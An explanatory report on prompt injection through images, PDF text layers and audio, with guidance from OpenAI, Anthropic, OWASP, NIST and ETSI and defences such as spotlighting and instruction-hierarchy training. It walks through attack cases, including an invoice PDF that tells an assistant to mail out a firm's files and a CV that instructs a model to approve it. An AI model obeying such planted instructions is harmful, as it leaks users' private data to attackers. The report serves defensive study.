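# Images, PDFs and audio as untrusted input to AI systems: what security practice agrees on and where it falls short

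## How images, PDFs and recordings reach a language model

Prompt injection is an attack on software built on a large language model, the kind of program behind assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The attacker gets the system to treat content as an instruction, against the wishes of the people the system serves. This is possible because the model receives both its instructions and the material it works on as ordinary language, in the same form. The early cases involved typed text, but current models also accept photographs, scanned documents, spreadsheets and sound, all of which can contain words that a stranger wrote or spoke.

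Security engineers call such material untrusted input, meaning content that a system may use as information but must not follow as instructions. Developers and security agencies broadly agree on that rule but disagree about how to enforce it. Much of the disagreement is about what happens between a file's arrival and the model's answer.

### Tokens, context and tools

A language model works on tokens, small units of text that the software represents as numbers. A token is often a short word or a fragment of a longer one. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes which token is likely to come next, adds one to the sequence, and repeats until the answer is complete.

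The model starts from a sequence called the context, which contains everything it has to read at one time. In a commercial product, the context usually begins with the developer's instructions, such as what the assistant is for and what it should refuse, followed by the user's messages and files. The application normally sends the whole context again at every turn. Anthropic's *Vision*, a guide for programmers using its Claude models, notes that each request in a longer conversation includes the full history, images included. A file sent with the first question is therefore still in the context at the tenth, unless the application removes it.

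A model on its own only produces output for someone to read, while an agent can also act. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) defines an AI agent as a system built on a language model that takes in several kinds of input, keeps track of state over many turns, carries out plans and changes its environment through tools. To set up a tool, the developer supplies a description of a function. OpenAI's *Voice agents* gives a toy example that takes the name of a city and returns the weather there. When a request calls for the function, the model writes out the function's name and the city instead of an answer. Ordinary software reads that output, runs the function and adds the result to the context, and the model continues from there. A function that sends mail works the same way, but it gives the model's output effects outside the chat window.

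Suppose a bookkeeper at a small firm uses an AI assistant that can search her mailbox, send mail from her account and open the firm's files. She receives an invoice as a PDF and asks the assistant to summarize it. The PDF contains an instruction for the assistant to send some of the firm's files to an outside address.

The bookkeeper is the user. The attacker is whoever wrote the sentence, perhaps the supplier or someone posing as the supplier, who has no account on the system and never types anything into it. The asset at risk is the firm's private records, and the harmful action is sending them out in a message, which security engineers call exfiltration. If the assistant summarises the invoice and mentions the odd request, no harm is done.

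In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), Simon Willison, a software developer who has followed attacks on AI agents for years, lists three conditions for data theft: access to private data, exposure to attacker-controlled content, and a way to send data out. An assistant that can read and send mail meets all three through the mailbox alone.

### Images

Words in a picture can reach a model through optical character recognition, in which a separate program converts them to text. The model receives only the text. This older method is still used, mostly for documents.

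Models with vision receive the picture itself. The software cuts it into small squares, or patches, and converts each one into a list of numbers of the same general kind that the model uses for words. Anthropic uses patches of 28 by 28 pixels and calls each one a visual token. An image *w* pixels wide and *h* pixels high becomes ⌈*w*/28⌉ × ⌈*h*/28⌉ visual tokens, where the brackets mean rounding up, so a picture of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels becomes 36 × 36 = 1,296. Other designs use fewer. Google's *Vision understanding*, a guide to its open Gemma models, gives 256 tokens as typical for an image. The software then places the visual tokens in the sequence next to the text.

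OpenAI's *Images and vision* explains that a model can understand text in an image, so nobody has to transcribe it first. Anthropic's worked examples for developers present the ability to follow instructions written in an image as a feature. In one example, the developer sends a picture with writing and an arrow added to it and no separate question, and the writing serves as the prompt. This is useful for someone who marks up their own screenshot. But because model developers want and advertise this ability, they can't simply remove it to protect users from malicious instructions.

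An image can change before it reaches the model. Anthropic shrinks images that exceed a model's limits (on models before Claude 4.7, a screenshot of 3,840 by 2,160 pixels is reduced to 1,456 by 819) and uses only the first frame of an animation. A person who inspects the original at full size therefore sees a somewhat different picture from the one the model gets. Claude does not receive the file's metadata, such as the date and place stored by a camera, so text hidden there cannot reach the model unless an application extracts it and adds it to the context.

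### PDFs

A PDF describes how pages should look. Most PDFs also store their words as characters, called the text layer, so that people can search and copy them. A scanned letter may have no text layer, or character recognition software may have added one later, along with any mistakes it made.

Software can give a model a PDF's text layer, images of its pages, or both. The large developers have settled on both. Anthropic's *PDF support* describes a system that converts each page into an image, extracts the text, and supplies the two together. OpenAI's *File inputs* describes the same procedure for models with vision. Google's *Document understanding* explains that Gemini uses vision to read pages and, from Gemini 3 onwards, also receives the embedded text. Google does not charge for the extra text tokens, so a developer would not see the second copy on the bill.

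Giving the model both a PDF's text layer and an image of each page is useful because the text gives exact figures and the image shows tables, charts and layout. But the two may not match. A bookkeeper who opens an invoice sees the page as her viewer displays it, while the model also receives the characters stored in the file, including any that the viewer does not show. The difference is usually accidental, as with a garbled scan. Still, a person who has looked carefully at the invoice cannot vouch for everything the model will read in it, and an automatic check of the extracted text alone does not cover the page image.

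Whether a model receives only a PDF's text or its page images as well can depend on a setting that seems unrelated to security. Amazon Bedrock, a service through which companies rent models, has an interface that can give Claude a PDF in two ways. The basic mode passes on only the extracted text, which takes roughly 1,000 tokens for a three-page file. The other mode adds the page images and takes about 7,000. According to Anthropic, the mode depends on whether the developer has enabled citations. A developer who turns on citations therefore also lets outsiders supply images to the model, perhaps without realizing it.

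What reaches the model also depends on the file format. If the supplier had sent the invoice as a Word document, OpenAI would extract the text and leave out any embedded pictures. OpenAI advises developers who need the charts to convert the file to PDF first. For a spreadsheet, OpenAI's software parses up to the first 1,000 rows of each sheet and adds a model-generated summary. The context then contains a paraphrase of untrusted content, written before the main task begins.

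Intermediaries add more variation. OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many companies' models, uses a model's own file reading where it exists and a character recognition engine where it doesn't, unless the developer chooses an engine. If the model cannot accept images, OpenRouter removes them and forwards only the parsed text. Changing only the model name in a request can therefore change the route by which the same invoice reaches the model.

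### Recordings

Audio can also reach a model by two routes. In one, which OpenAI calls a chained pipeline, one program turns speech into text, an agent works on the text, and a third stage turns the agent's reply into speech. OpenAI recommends this pipeline to developers who want to see or alter what passes between the stages, for example to store the transcript or run a policy check before the agent responds.

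The alternative is to give the recording to the model directly. Google's *Audio understanding* lists Gemini's rate as 32 tokens per second of sound and its limit as nine and a half hours per prompt, or about 1.1 million tokens. The software first merges stereo and other multi-channel recordings into a single channel. Gemini also picks up sounds other than speech, such as birdsong and sirens, and can estimate a speaker's emotion. A plain transcript would lose most of this information. OpenAI also has models that take audio directly, and a hybrid product, GPT-Live, in which one model conducts the spoken conversation and hands reasoning and tool use to another.

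The chained pipeline produces a transcript that someone can inspect, though it may contain errors. When the model receives audio directly, there is no transcript unless the developer makes one with a separate program, and that transcript may not match what the model extracted from the audio.

Live voice makes it harder to separate a user's commands from untrusted input. When a bookkeeper gives an assistant a PDF invoice, her request and the invoice arrive as separate objects. If she talks to the assistant through a microphone, the same audio can contain both her commands and a voice from a loudspeaker across the room. Gemini can mark which passages come from different speakers, but a label such as "Speaker 2" does not establish who that speaker is or what they may ask for.

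### One context for everyone

However the invoice arrived, its contents are now in the same context as the developer's instructions and the bookkeeper's request. The programming interfaces label each block with a type, such as text, image or document, and each message with a role, such as user.

Role labels don't always separate a file from the user's question about it. In the sample requests that Anthropic and OpenAI publish, the PDF and the question are in a single message with the role "user". If a developer copies the sample and a bookkeeper asks about a supplier's PDF, the request labels the supplier's text as the bookkeeper's. When an agent fetches the file through a tool, the contents come back as a tool result, which makes them easier to tell apart from the user's words.

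*SoK* (2026), a systematisation of research on prompt injection, sets out the ranking of authority that most defenders have in mind. The provider's instructions have full authority, the developer's have high authority and the user's message has medium authority. Uploaded files, web pages, tool outputs and text that a user merely quotes have none. The invoice therefore has no authority on this ranking, even when it arrives inside a user's message.

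Software can enforce such a ranking only if it can keep the ranks separate, and inside the model they are mixed together. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) observes that instructions and data share one context window with no cryptographically enforced separation between them. A role label reaches the model as part of the same sequence. Developers train models to take the label into account, and it may well influence the answer, but it does not guarantee that the model will follow the ranking.

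### Injection and jailbreaking

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C attributes prompt injection to how applications are designed. Developers combine their own instructions with untrusted content in one prompt, then treat the model's response as if there were a firm boundary between the two.

In direct prompt injection, the attacker is a party to the conversation. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments (2026)* describes it as user input that overrides the system's instructions. For example, a customer might get a shop's chatbot to abandon its assigned task or reveal the developer's confidential instructions. In indirect prompt injection, the instruction is in outside material that the system reads while working for somebody else. The invoice is one example, and David C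 gives another, a job applicant's CV that contains an instruction to approve it. The instruction takes effect when a recruiter's software uses a model to score the applicants.

Jailbreaking is different because the user is the one trying to get content that the developer trained the model to refuse. It would be a jailbreak if the bookkeeper herself tried to coax instructions for making a weapon out of her assistant. No third party would be involved, and no user would be deceived.

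*SoK* defines a jailbreak by its goal and an injection by its mechanism, so one attack can be both. Text counts as an injection only if there is an instruction from a developer or user for it to override, however the attacker phrases it. A planted document that leads a model to produce prohibited material for a user who only wanted a summary meets both definitions.

Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework*, instead distinguish the direct and indirect cases by authority, which seems more useful for the invoice. In the indirect case, the command comes from a source with no right to give one, and the agent becomes what security engineers call a confused deputy. In the direct case, a genuine user asks for something that higher-ranking instructions rule out. Checking where a command came from can catch only the indirect case.

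The wording of a command also doesn't establish whether it is an attack. For each of the 45 injection tasks in AgentDojo and WASP, two collections of tests for agents, the paper gives an everyday situation in which a legitimate user might ask for the same action. For example, changing the recipient of a recurring payment is an attack in the test, but a tenant might request it after a landlord changes banks. The method is weak, because a plausible story is a low bar and a single author both wrote the stories and judged whether each task met it, but the conclusion still holds. The bookkeeper might properly ask her assistant to send the firm's files to an outside accountant, so it is the authorship of the sentence in the invoice that makes it an attack.

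### Where the term came from

Willison (2022) proposed the name "prompt injection" on 12 September 2022 in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*. The day before, Riley Goodside had published examples in which GPT-3, then OpenAI's main language model, dropped a translation task because the text to be translated contained an instruction to do something else. Willison took the name from SQL injection, an older attack in which a database runs part of a visitor's form input as a command. Programmers prevent this by sending the command and the data separately, and he hoped that models might one day accept instructions and data separately too. By April 2023 he had added a note calling this "extremely difficult, if not impossible" with the current architecture of language models.

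Willison (2024) objected that people kept saying "prompt injection" when they meant jailbreaking, and a year later he was still complaining that many took it to mean a user typing tricks into a chatbot. Readers therefore need to check who was attacking whom in reports of "prompt injection".

Until 2023, most work assumed that the person attacking the model was the person typing. That year, Greshake, Endres and colleagues described indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for*. In this form, an attacker places instructions in material that a system is likely to retrieve, and never interacts with the system directly. They demonstrated it on Microsoft's Bing Chat, code-completion tools and test applications they had built on GPT-4. They also anticipated assistants that would follow instructions in an email to look up personal data and send messages, which is roughly the bookkeeper's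 situation. They listed images as a possible future route and included one example they had made themselves.

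## What developers and security agencies now agree on

In May 2024, a little over a year after Greshake and colleagues described indirect prompt injection, OpenAI published a rule for handling it. Standards bodies, government agencies and other large developers have since published guidance based on the same principle, that untrusted input has no authority over an AI system. Most of them add that filters will miss some attacks, so builders should limit what a misled system can do. The guidance varies in force, and much of it barely covers anything other than text.

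### OpenAI's rule on untrusted data

OpenAI describes how its models should behave in a public document called the Model Spec. *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024) presented the first draft as guidance for the researchers and trainers who shape a model through people's ratings of its answers. That draft already contained the rule that models should assume quoted text, multimodal data (pictures, sound and other input that isn't text), file attachments and tool outputs contain untrusted data, and should treat any instruction inside them as information.

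Willison (2024), in *OpenAI Model Spec, May 2024 edition*, noticed the same day that some of the principles related to prompt injection. But the line he quoted was about conflicting instructions from a developer and a user, which is direct prompt injection. OpenAI also seems to have added audio gradually. The first edition's definition of a message, reprinted in DaoCloud's *Large Language Model Spec*, gives an image as its only example of multimodal data. By October 2025 the definition read "image or audio", and OpenAI had added a separate category for untrusted text.

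The Model Spec's 27 October 2025 edition (OpenAI, 2025) assigns authority to an instruction according to where it appears. The highest level is "root", the Spec's own fixed rules, followed by system messages from OpenAI, the developer, the user, and guidelines that context can override. The lowest level, "No Authority", covers tool messages, quoted text, multimodal data and the model's own earlier messages.

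The model first collects candidate instructions, which come only from the Spec itself and from unquoted plain text in system, developer and user messages. It then discards any that conflict with a higher-level instruction, have been replaced by a later message at the same level, or look like mistakes, and follows the rest.

Under OpenAI's rule, an instruction in an invoice therefore has no authority unless someone with authority delegates it to the invoice. This is stricter than ranking the instruction last, because a model follows a low-ranking instruction when no higher-ranking one contradicts it. The bookkeeper who asked for a summary never told her assistant not to send the firm's files to a stranger, so under a simple ranking nothing would have overridden the invoice's instruction to send them. The rule has root status, which means developers and users cannot switch it off, though they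 can delegate authority to a particular source.

An instruction gains no authority by passing through a summary, because the model's own messages have no authority either. If an assistant summarises a malicious document and rereads the summary ten turns later, anything carried over from the document is still only information.

OpenAI advises developers to put untrusted text in a dedicated block where one is available, and otherwise in YAML, JSON or XML, which mark where a piece of data begins and ends. It warns that without such marking, it can be "extremely difficult" for a model to tell malicious instructions from the developer's own. An image needs no wrapper because its type already identifies it as untrusted. But if character recognition software extracts the words first, they arrive as ordinary text, and nothing identifies them as untrusted unless the developer marks them. The same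 is true of a transcript in a chained voice pipeline.

Under a literal reading of the rule, a user's spoken commands have no authority because her voice is multimodal data. A developer can fix this by writing instructions that give authority to the audio. But if the audio also includes a voice from a loudspeaker across the room, that voice gets the same authority unless the system can tell the two voices apart.

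Users also paste text from elsewhere without quotation marks. OpenAI asks the model to make its best guess about where the pasted text begins and ends and to treat it as quoted. If the source of an instruction is still unclear, the model should ask before taking any action with serious consequences.

### What changed by October 2026

OpenAI has revised the ranking several times but kept outside content at the bottom. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* summarises the February 2025 order as platform, developer, user and guideline, with untrusted data ignored by default. In September 2025, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company renamed the platform level "root" and placed it above system messages. The October 2025 edition clarified that a relevant tool output may sometimes have implicit authority, if following it matches what the user wants and avoids unintended side effects.

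The newest edition of OpenAI's Model Spec dates from 29 October 2026. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that it updates the chain of command, OpenAI's name for its ranking of instructions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, worked from a comparison of the old and new texts and found the ranking "fundamentally unchanged". The comparison is better evidence on this point because the news item summarises OpenAI's announcement.

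Other changes in that edition affect prompt injection more directly. Mowshowitz reports that third-party manipulation of a model is now its own risk category. OpenAI previously treated it as a form of misaligned goals, alongside simple misunderstandings of a task. Mowshowitz also found that OpenAI had moved the principle on controlling side effects from root to user level, so an explicit instruction can override it. He regretted this, although the answer he got from an AI model was that the change made no practical difference. A rule requiring the model to treat side effects as real, even in what looks like a test, remains at root level.

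A new section of OpenAI's Model Spec covers context from files, memory, earlier conversations and tool results. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a German trade report, describes an example close to the bookkeeper's work, in which an agent pays invoices automatically but asks first if the bank details have changed. The agent does not need to detect an attack, because a changed account number is enough reason to check, whether the supplier has switched banks or someone has forged the invoice.

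According to KIberblick, under the same section a preference the model infers from context cannot override an explicit instruction at the same or a higher level. The model should also consider who will see the information, since what suits a private answer may be inappropriate in an email. A model that did this reliably would have a second reason not to send the firm's records to an unknown address.

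All of this describes intended behaviour, and both the 2025 and 2026 editions state that OpenAI's production models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec.

### Standards and other developers' guidance

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, put prompt injection first in its *Top 10 for LLM Applications 2025*. In December 2025 it added a *Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, headed by "agent goal hijack", in which an attacker changes an agent's goal. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) covers indirect prompt injection in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), its catalogue of attacks on AI systems and ways to reduce them.

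The European standards body ETSI published TS 104 223, a set of baseline security requirements for AI, in April 2025. It is written as a standard, with provisions that organisations "shall" meet, but like most ETSI documents it is voluntary unless a contract or law requires compliance. A European Standard based on it, EN 304 223, followed in early 2026.

Among developers' documents, Anthropic's constitution for Claude (January 2026) comes closest to the Model Spec. Under it, Claude should treat instructions in documents, search results and tool results as information to weigh rather than as orders. Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) and Microsoft's *How Microsoft defends against indirect prompt injection attacks* (2025) instead describe how the two companies protect their own products.

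Guidance for programmers can be blunter. *LLM security guidelines* applies to people who write code for Chromium, the open-source project on which Google Chrome is built. *Prompt injection* is a page in the manual for OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent that people run on their own machines.

| Source | Date | Status | Outside content named | What builders should do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Model Spec | October 2025; revised October 2026 | Policy for its own models | Quoted text, multimodal data, file attachments, tool outputs | Mark untrusted text; tell the model how far to trust each tool |
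| Anthropic, constitution | January 2026 | Policy for its own models | Documents, search results, tool results | Addressed to the model, not to builders |
| Google, layered defence | June 2025 | Account of its own practice | Emails, documents, calendar invitations | Combine model training, classifiers, link removal and user confirmation |
| Microsoft, indirect injection | July 2025 | Account of its own practice | Web pages, emails, documents | Mark outside text, detect attacks, block known harmful outcomes by fixed rules |
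| Chromium | Undated | Project guidelines | Any input to a model | Treat all model output as untrustworthy; parse complex formats in isolation |
| OpenClaw | Undated | Product manual | Web results and pages, emails, documents, attachments, pasted logs and code | Choose a strong model, then restrict tools, commands and channels |
| OWASP, LLM list | November 2024 | Voluntary advice | Websites, files, images | Filter, separate outside content, limit privileges, require approval for risky actions |
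| OWASP, agentic list | December 2025 | Voluntary advice | Uploaded documents, retrieved content, tool outputs, messages from other agents | Treat natural-language input as untrusted; limit privileges and autonomy |
| NIST, attack catalogue | March 2025 | Voluntary reference | Documents, web pages and other resources read during use | Design on the assumption that injection can succeed |
| ETSI TS 104 223 | April 2025 | Voluntary standard | Inputs and data sources in general | Build systems to withstand hostile input; grant only necessary permissions |

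### Where the guidance converges

OpenAI and Anthropic address the rule about authority to the model, while most of the others address it to the builder. In the bookkeeper's case, the model should not follow instructions in the invoice, and the builder should design the surrounding program to allow for the possibility that it does.

Chromium's guidelines contain the strictest version of this principle for developers. If an attacker can control any input to a model, programmers must assume that the attacker controls all of its output. This applies to a photograph or a recording as much as to a web page. It also rules out having one model clean a suspicious file before another reads it, because Chromium holds that models cannot sanitise data. A cleaned-up version of the invoice would be as untrustworthy as the original. The model-generated summary that OpenAI adds to a spreadsheet would be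 untrustworthy for the same reason.

Images, PDFs and audio also pose a separate danger because their formats are complicated. A malformed file can exploit a bug in the software that opens it, even if the file contains no words. Chromium's guidelines therefore require programmers to parse complex formats in a sandbox, an isolated process that can do little damage if an attacker takes it over. Such exploits are older than prompt injection, and training a model to ignore instructions does not prevent them.

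Developers and security agencies agree that filtering alone is not enough. OWASP recommends filters but says it is unclear whether any foolproof prevention exists. NIST says existing measures do not stop every technique and advises designers to plan for attacks that succeed. Google and Microsoft place several protections around a model so that one may catch what another misses. OpenAI has invested heavily in training models to respect the ranking of instructions, but its Model Spec acknowledges that model behaviour alone cannot deal with every risk.

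The advice on limiting consequences draws on least privilege, the long-standing security principle that a component should have only the access its task requires. An assistant that summarises invoices, for example, needs to read one file but not to send mail. ETSI recommends that an AI system's permissions on other systems go no further than its function requires. OpenAI cites the same principle in its rules for agents, which call for an agreed scope that includes the permitted tools, a spending limit and a time by which the agent must stop.

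TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* brings this advice to ordinary companies. It recommends that application code check every tool call against the authenticated user's permissions, and that a person approve every payment, data export and destructive operation. A message from the bookkeeper's account would pass the first check, because she is entitled to send the firm's files. The approval step could stop the message if she reads what she is approving. OpenAI warns that users who must confirm trivial actions may start confirming everything out of habit.

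### Why agreement formed

The main reason is that models can now use tools. The examples in OpenAI's Model Spec show the shift. The 2024 edition illustrated the chain of command with a pupil who tells a maths tutor to ignore its instructions and solve the problem for him. The harm is small if the model complies, because the pupil only avoids some algebra. The October 2025 edition kept that example and added others in which text from outside sources instructs an assistant to search a user's mail for identity numbers or weaken a company's login security.

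OpenAI gives the same explanation for its revisions. It attributed the September 2025 changes to models moving "beyond chat into more agentic use cases", and it added the principles on scope and side effects after releasing ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks on the web. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI's announcement of the October 2026 edition, also refers to models that take more consequential actions in the world.

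Researchers kept demonstrating such attacks after Bing Chat. They extracted private data through Google's Bard later in 2023 and through Microsoft 365 Copilot in 2025, for example. Because the products came from different companies and ran on different models, it became hard to dismiss prompt injection as one vendor's bug. The National Cyber Security Centre's description of it as a flaw in application design fitted all these products.

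These documents are not all independent judgements. OWASP and NIST both cite Greshake and colleagues. ETSI developed its specification from a code of practice that the British government published in January 2025, with the National Cyber Security Centre's involvement. The developers also have a commercial interest in saying that no defence is complete, because this shifts some of the responsibility to the businesses that build on their models. But the developers would sell more agents if they could promise that injection was solved, so their admission that it remains unsolved is fairly credible.

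### What remains open, and who stands outside

The guidance does not specify where the rule should be enforced. A developer could comply with much of it by training a model well and adding a classifier, or by building software that enforces the rule whatever the model does. OpenClaw's manual combines the two, calling the choice of model the "first and cheapest layer" and recommending hard limits outside the model for any damage the owner could not accept. The documents also do not specify how low the rate of successful attacks must be before an agent may safely handle something like a firm's mailbox.

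Coverage of images and audio is thin. OWASP's list for language models includes a case in which an attacker hides an instruction in an image, and OpenAI's rule covers both images and audio by name. Other guidance tends to include them only under broad words such as "inputs", "files" or "attachments". OpenClaw's list of untrusted content mentions neither, and OWASP's agentic list focuses on natural-language input. A developer who works through these lists could protect the text of a PDF and overlook the page images in the same file.

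The advice on marking untrusted content also has no good equivalent for images. A developer can put quotation marks around a paragraph, but a screenshot may contain both a stranger's web page and an arrow and note added by the user. Under OpenAI's rule, nothing in the image has authority by default, whereas in Anthropic's examples for developers, such a note can serve as the prompt. Each approach is reasonable for the case it was designed for, but a marked-up screenshot of a hostile page combines the two cases.

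Developers have no treaty or common text to sign, and each policy covers only its owner's systems. The Model Spec governs OpenAI's models. OpenAI has released the text into the public domain, and KIberblick suggests it as a template for teams that use other companies' models, but adopting the document does not make those models follow it. Google's layered defences protect its Gemini products, but someone who downloads an open Gemma model and connects it to a mailbox has to build equivalent protections. OpenClaw warns that smaller and older models are much easier to steer, and those are often the ones that people can afford to run on their own machines.

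## The view that models can be trained to ignore instructions in data

OpenClaw warns that smaller and older models are easier to steer, which implies that resistance to injected instructions varies between models and that developers may be able to train for it. The large developers have invested most in this idea, with OpenAI and Anthropic both training their models against injections. Academic groups have also published methods that anyone can apply to an open model.

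The bookkeeper's invoice shows why this training is attractive. Her account is allowed to send the firm's files, so a permission check would let the attacker's message through, but a model that ignores the instruction in the invoice never writes that message. It also gives her an accurate summary, which no control on outgoing mail can ensure. The developer trains the model once, and every application built on it benefits. Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) point out in *Meta-SecAlign* that the trained model costs no more to run.

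### Marking outside content

A model can treat outside content differently only if it can recognise it. Hines, Lopez and colleagues at Microsoft proposed marking such content so plainly that a model would notice it without extra training, in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (2024). In spotlighting, software transforms the document, and the developer's instructions explain the transformation and tell the model not to obey anything in the marked text.

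They tried three transformations. Delimiting puts a symbol before and after the document. Datamarking puts a symbol between all the words, so every part of the text is marked. Encoding rewrites the document in a scheme such as base64, which turns text into a string of letters and digits that a capable model can decode.

The test used 1,000 synthetic documents, each with an instruction to reply with a single keyword. An attack counted as successful only if the reply contained just that keyword. When GPT-3.5 Turbo summarised the documents without a defence, attacks succeeded on 50% to 60% of them. A warning in the developer's instructions made almost no difference. Delimiting halved the success rate, datamarking reduced it to 3.1%, and encoding reduced it to zero. When the model answered questions about the documents instead, the success rate was 8% with datamarking and 1.8% with encoding.

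Datamarking did no measurable harm to performance on four standard language tests. Encoding made GPT-3.5 Turbo perform much worse because it made decoding mistakes, but GPT-4 still performed well. Hines and colleagues therefore recommended encoding only for the strongest models and datamarking for the rest. They advised against delimiting because an attacker who learns the symbols can defeat it.

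"Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting" compares the mixing of instructions and data to early telephone networks, which sent control tones down the same line as the conversation. Some callers learned to imitate the tones and made free calls, until the networks moved the control signals to a separate channel. Language models have no separate channel, and the paper acknowledges that spotlighting makes instructions and data easier to tell apart but doesn't guarantee that a model will keep them separate.

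Google later tried a version that inserts a mark at short, regular intervals in an email's sender, subject and body. According to *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), the marks worked mainly by breaking up the tokens of the injected instruction, which made the model less likely to recognize it as an instruction. This benefit is less reliable than the intended one because it depends on how the tokenizer splits text in a particular language.

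The 2024 figures are out of date because they come from retired models and a very simple attack. Developers still mark data with role labels such as "tool", and they train models to take these labels into account. Hines and colleagues tested marking only on text, and a photograph of a page has no space characters where software could insert a symbol.

### Training on conflicts between ranked sources

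OpenAI taught a model to rank instructions by their source. Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) argued in *The Instruction Hierarchy* that models were open to attack because they gave a stranger's text the same priority as the developer's instructions. To correct this, they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, using further examples to adjust its weights, the numbers that determine its output.

Some examples contained compatible instructions. The team split a request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, into pieces, gave the pieces to sources of different rank, and trained the model to answer as if the whole request had come from the highest-ranking source. In other examples the instructions conflicted, and the right answer was the one the model would have given without seeing the lower-ranking instruction. To produce these answers for tasks like summarising, the team added a strong warning to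 the developer's instructions, discarded the cases where the injection still worked, and trained the model on the remaining answers with the warning removed from the instructions. For web browsing, a second model wrote the injections, and the team treated every instruction on a web page as one to ignore.

The model trained on the hierarchy examples was up to 63% more robust than the same model fine-tuned without them, with the largest gain against attempts to extract the developer's instructions. It was up to 34% more robust against kinds of attack left out of training, including injections through tools other than the browser. Its general abilities stayed level, but in two tests of harmless requests designed to look like attacks, it wrongly refused or ignored more of them.

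Simply describing the ranking in the developer's instructions worked much less well. The prompt for that comparison ranked instructions in images and audio above text from tools, but under OpenAI's current rule neither has any authority. Wallace and colleagues worked only with text and left images and audio for future work.

OpenAI replaced this training set in March 2026. In announcing the new one, OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) traced prompt injection, leaks of private information and requests for disallowed content to the same failure to rank sources, so that one kind of training might reduce all three. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, give the ranking an exact form. Let B₀ be the set of all possible responses. Take the sources in order (system, developer, user, tool), and let Cᵢ be the set of responses that satisfy the instructions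 of source *i*. Then

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if the two sets have any response in common, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ otherwise.

The model should choose its response from the last set. Each source thus narrows the choice further, unless its instructions contradict those above it.

Taken literally, the formula, like any simple ranking, blocks an instruction only when it conflicts with a higher-ranked one. Sending the files does not conflict with the bookkeeper's request for a summary, so the malicious invoice succeeds. The 2024 training avoided this by teaching the model to ignore every instruction from a browser or other tool.

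Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task, receives a score, and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. Each task had a high-ranking instruction, such as never to reveal a PIN, and a short program that checked whether the response obeyed it. The team used programs for this check because a model can learn to fool another model that grades it. A separate attacker model wrote a conflicting message from a lower-ranking source, tried it on the current version of GPT-5-Mini, and revised it within a fixed limit.

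Average robustness across 16 tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. On an internal set of injections aimed at agents, the share that the model resisted rose from 44% to 100%, although the attacker could not revise the injections. On CyberSecEval 2, a public test, the score rose only from 88% to 91%. Scores in mathematics and science held up, but the model did slightly worse in conversation, where its answers beat those of an older OpenAI model in 66% of comparisons, down from 71%. The training set also included harmless requests that looked forbidden, and refusing them counted as failure. Without these requests, the score for avoiding needless refusals fell from 0.95 to 0.83.

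One of the team's findings supports fixing the problem in the model itself. Basic protections around GPT-5-Mini, such as repeating the higher-ranking instruction or having a second model rewrite the answer, made the original model more robust but slightly less capable. After the training, the same protections added little robustness and reduced ability more, and some made both worse. However, a monitor that checked the output still slowed down an automated attacker that kept learning.

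Other groups have varied the training data. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) turns two competing text-processing instructions into programs and runs both, which produces a correct and an incorrect answer without needing a human or a model to judge them. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) ranks instructions at five levels and treats violations of the highest levels as the most serious.

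### Rewarding the answer that ignores the injection

A simpler scheme has only two ranks, a prompt that the model should follow and data that it should not follow. In *StruQ*, Chen, Piet and colleagues (2024) built a front end that separates the two with reserved tokens and deletes those tokens from incoming data, so that outsiders cannot forge the boundary. They fine-tuned two open models, Llama-7B and Mistral-7B. About half of the training examples were clean. In most of the others, the data contained an instruction taken from a different example, and the target answer ignored it.

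Hand-written attacks succeeded in up to 96% of 208 test cases against the undefended models, but none succeeded in more than 2% against the trained models. Usefulness, measured by how often a judge preferred the model's answers to an older model's, was essentially unchanged for Llama and fell from 80.0% to 78.7% for Mistral. But an attack that searches automatically for effective text still succeeded in 58% of cases against Llama and 56% against Mistral.

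In *SecAlign*, Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024) attributed StruQ's weakness to its training target. StruQ makes the right answer more likely, but a model can produce so many answers that this barely affects the probability of the wrong one. SecAlign therefore trains on both right and wrong answers.

In one example, the developer's instruction is to write a Python function for the task provided. The data describes the task, which is to determine whether a number is prime. The injected sentence is "Do dinosaurs exist?" Together these make up the context, *x*. The preferred answer, *g*, is the Python function, and the rejected answer, *b*, is that dinosaurs are extinct. The question is harmless, and the model would be right to answer it if the developer had asked, but the example trains the model to ignore it because it is in the data. Nobody has to write or label such examples by hand,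 because the instructions and both answers come from an existing dataset.

The training method, direct preference optimization, adjusts the weights to reduce this quantity, called the loss:

*L* = −log σ( β [ log( *p*(*g*|*x*) / *q*(*g*|*x*) ) − log( *p*(*b*|*x*) / *q*(*b*|*x*) ) ] )

- *p*(*g*|*x*) is the probability that the model in training gives the preferred answer in context *x*, and *p*(*b*|*x*) is the same for the rejected answer.
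- *q* stands for the corresponding probabilities in the reference model, a frozen copy from before the training.
- β controls how strongly the loss responds to a departure from the reference model. SecAlign uses 0.1.
- σ is the function σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1.

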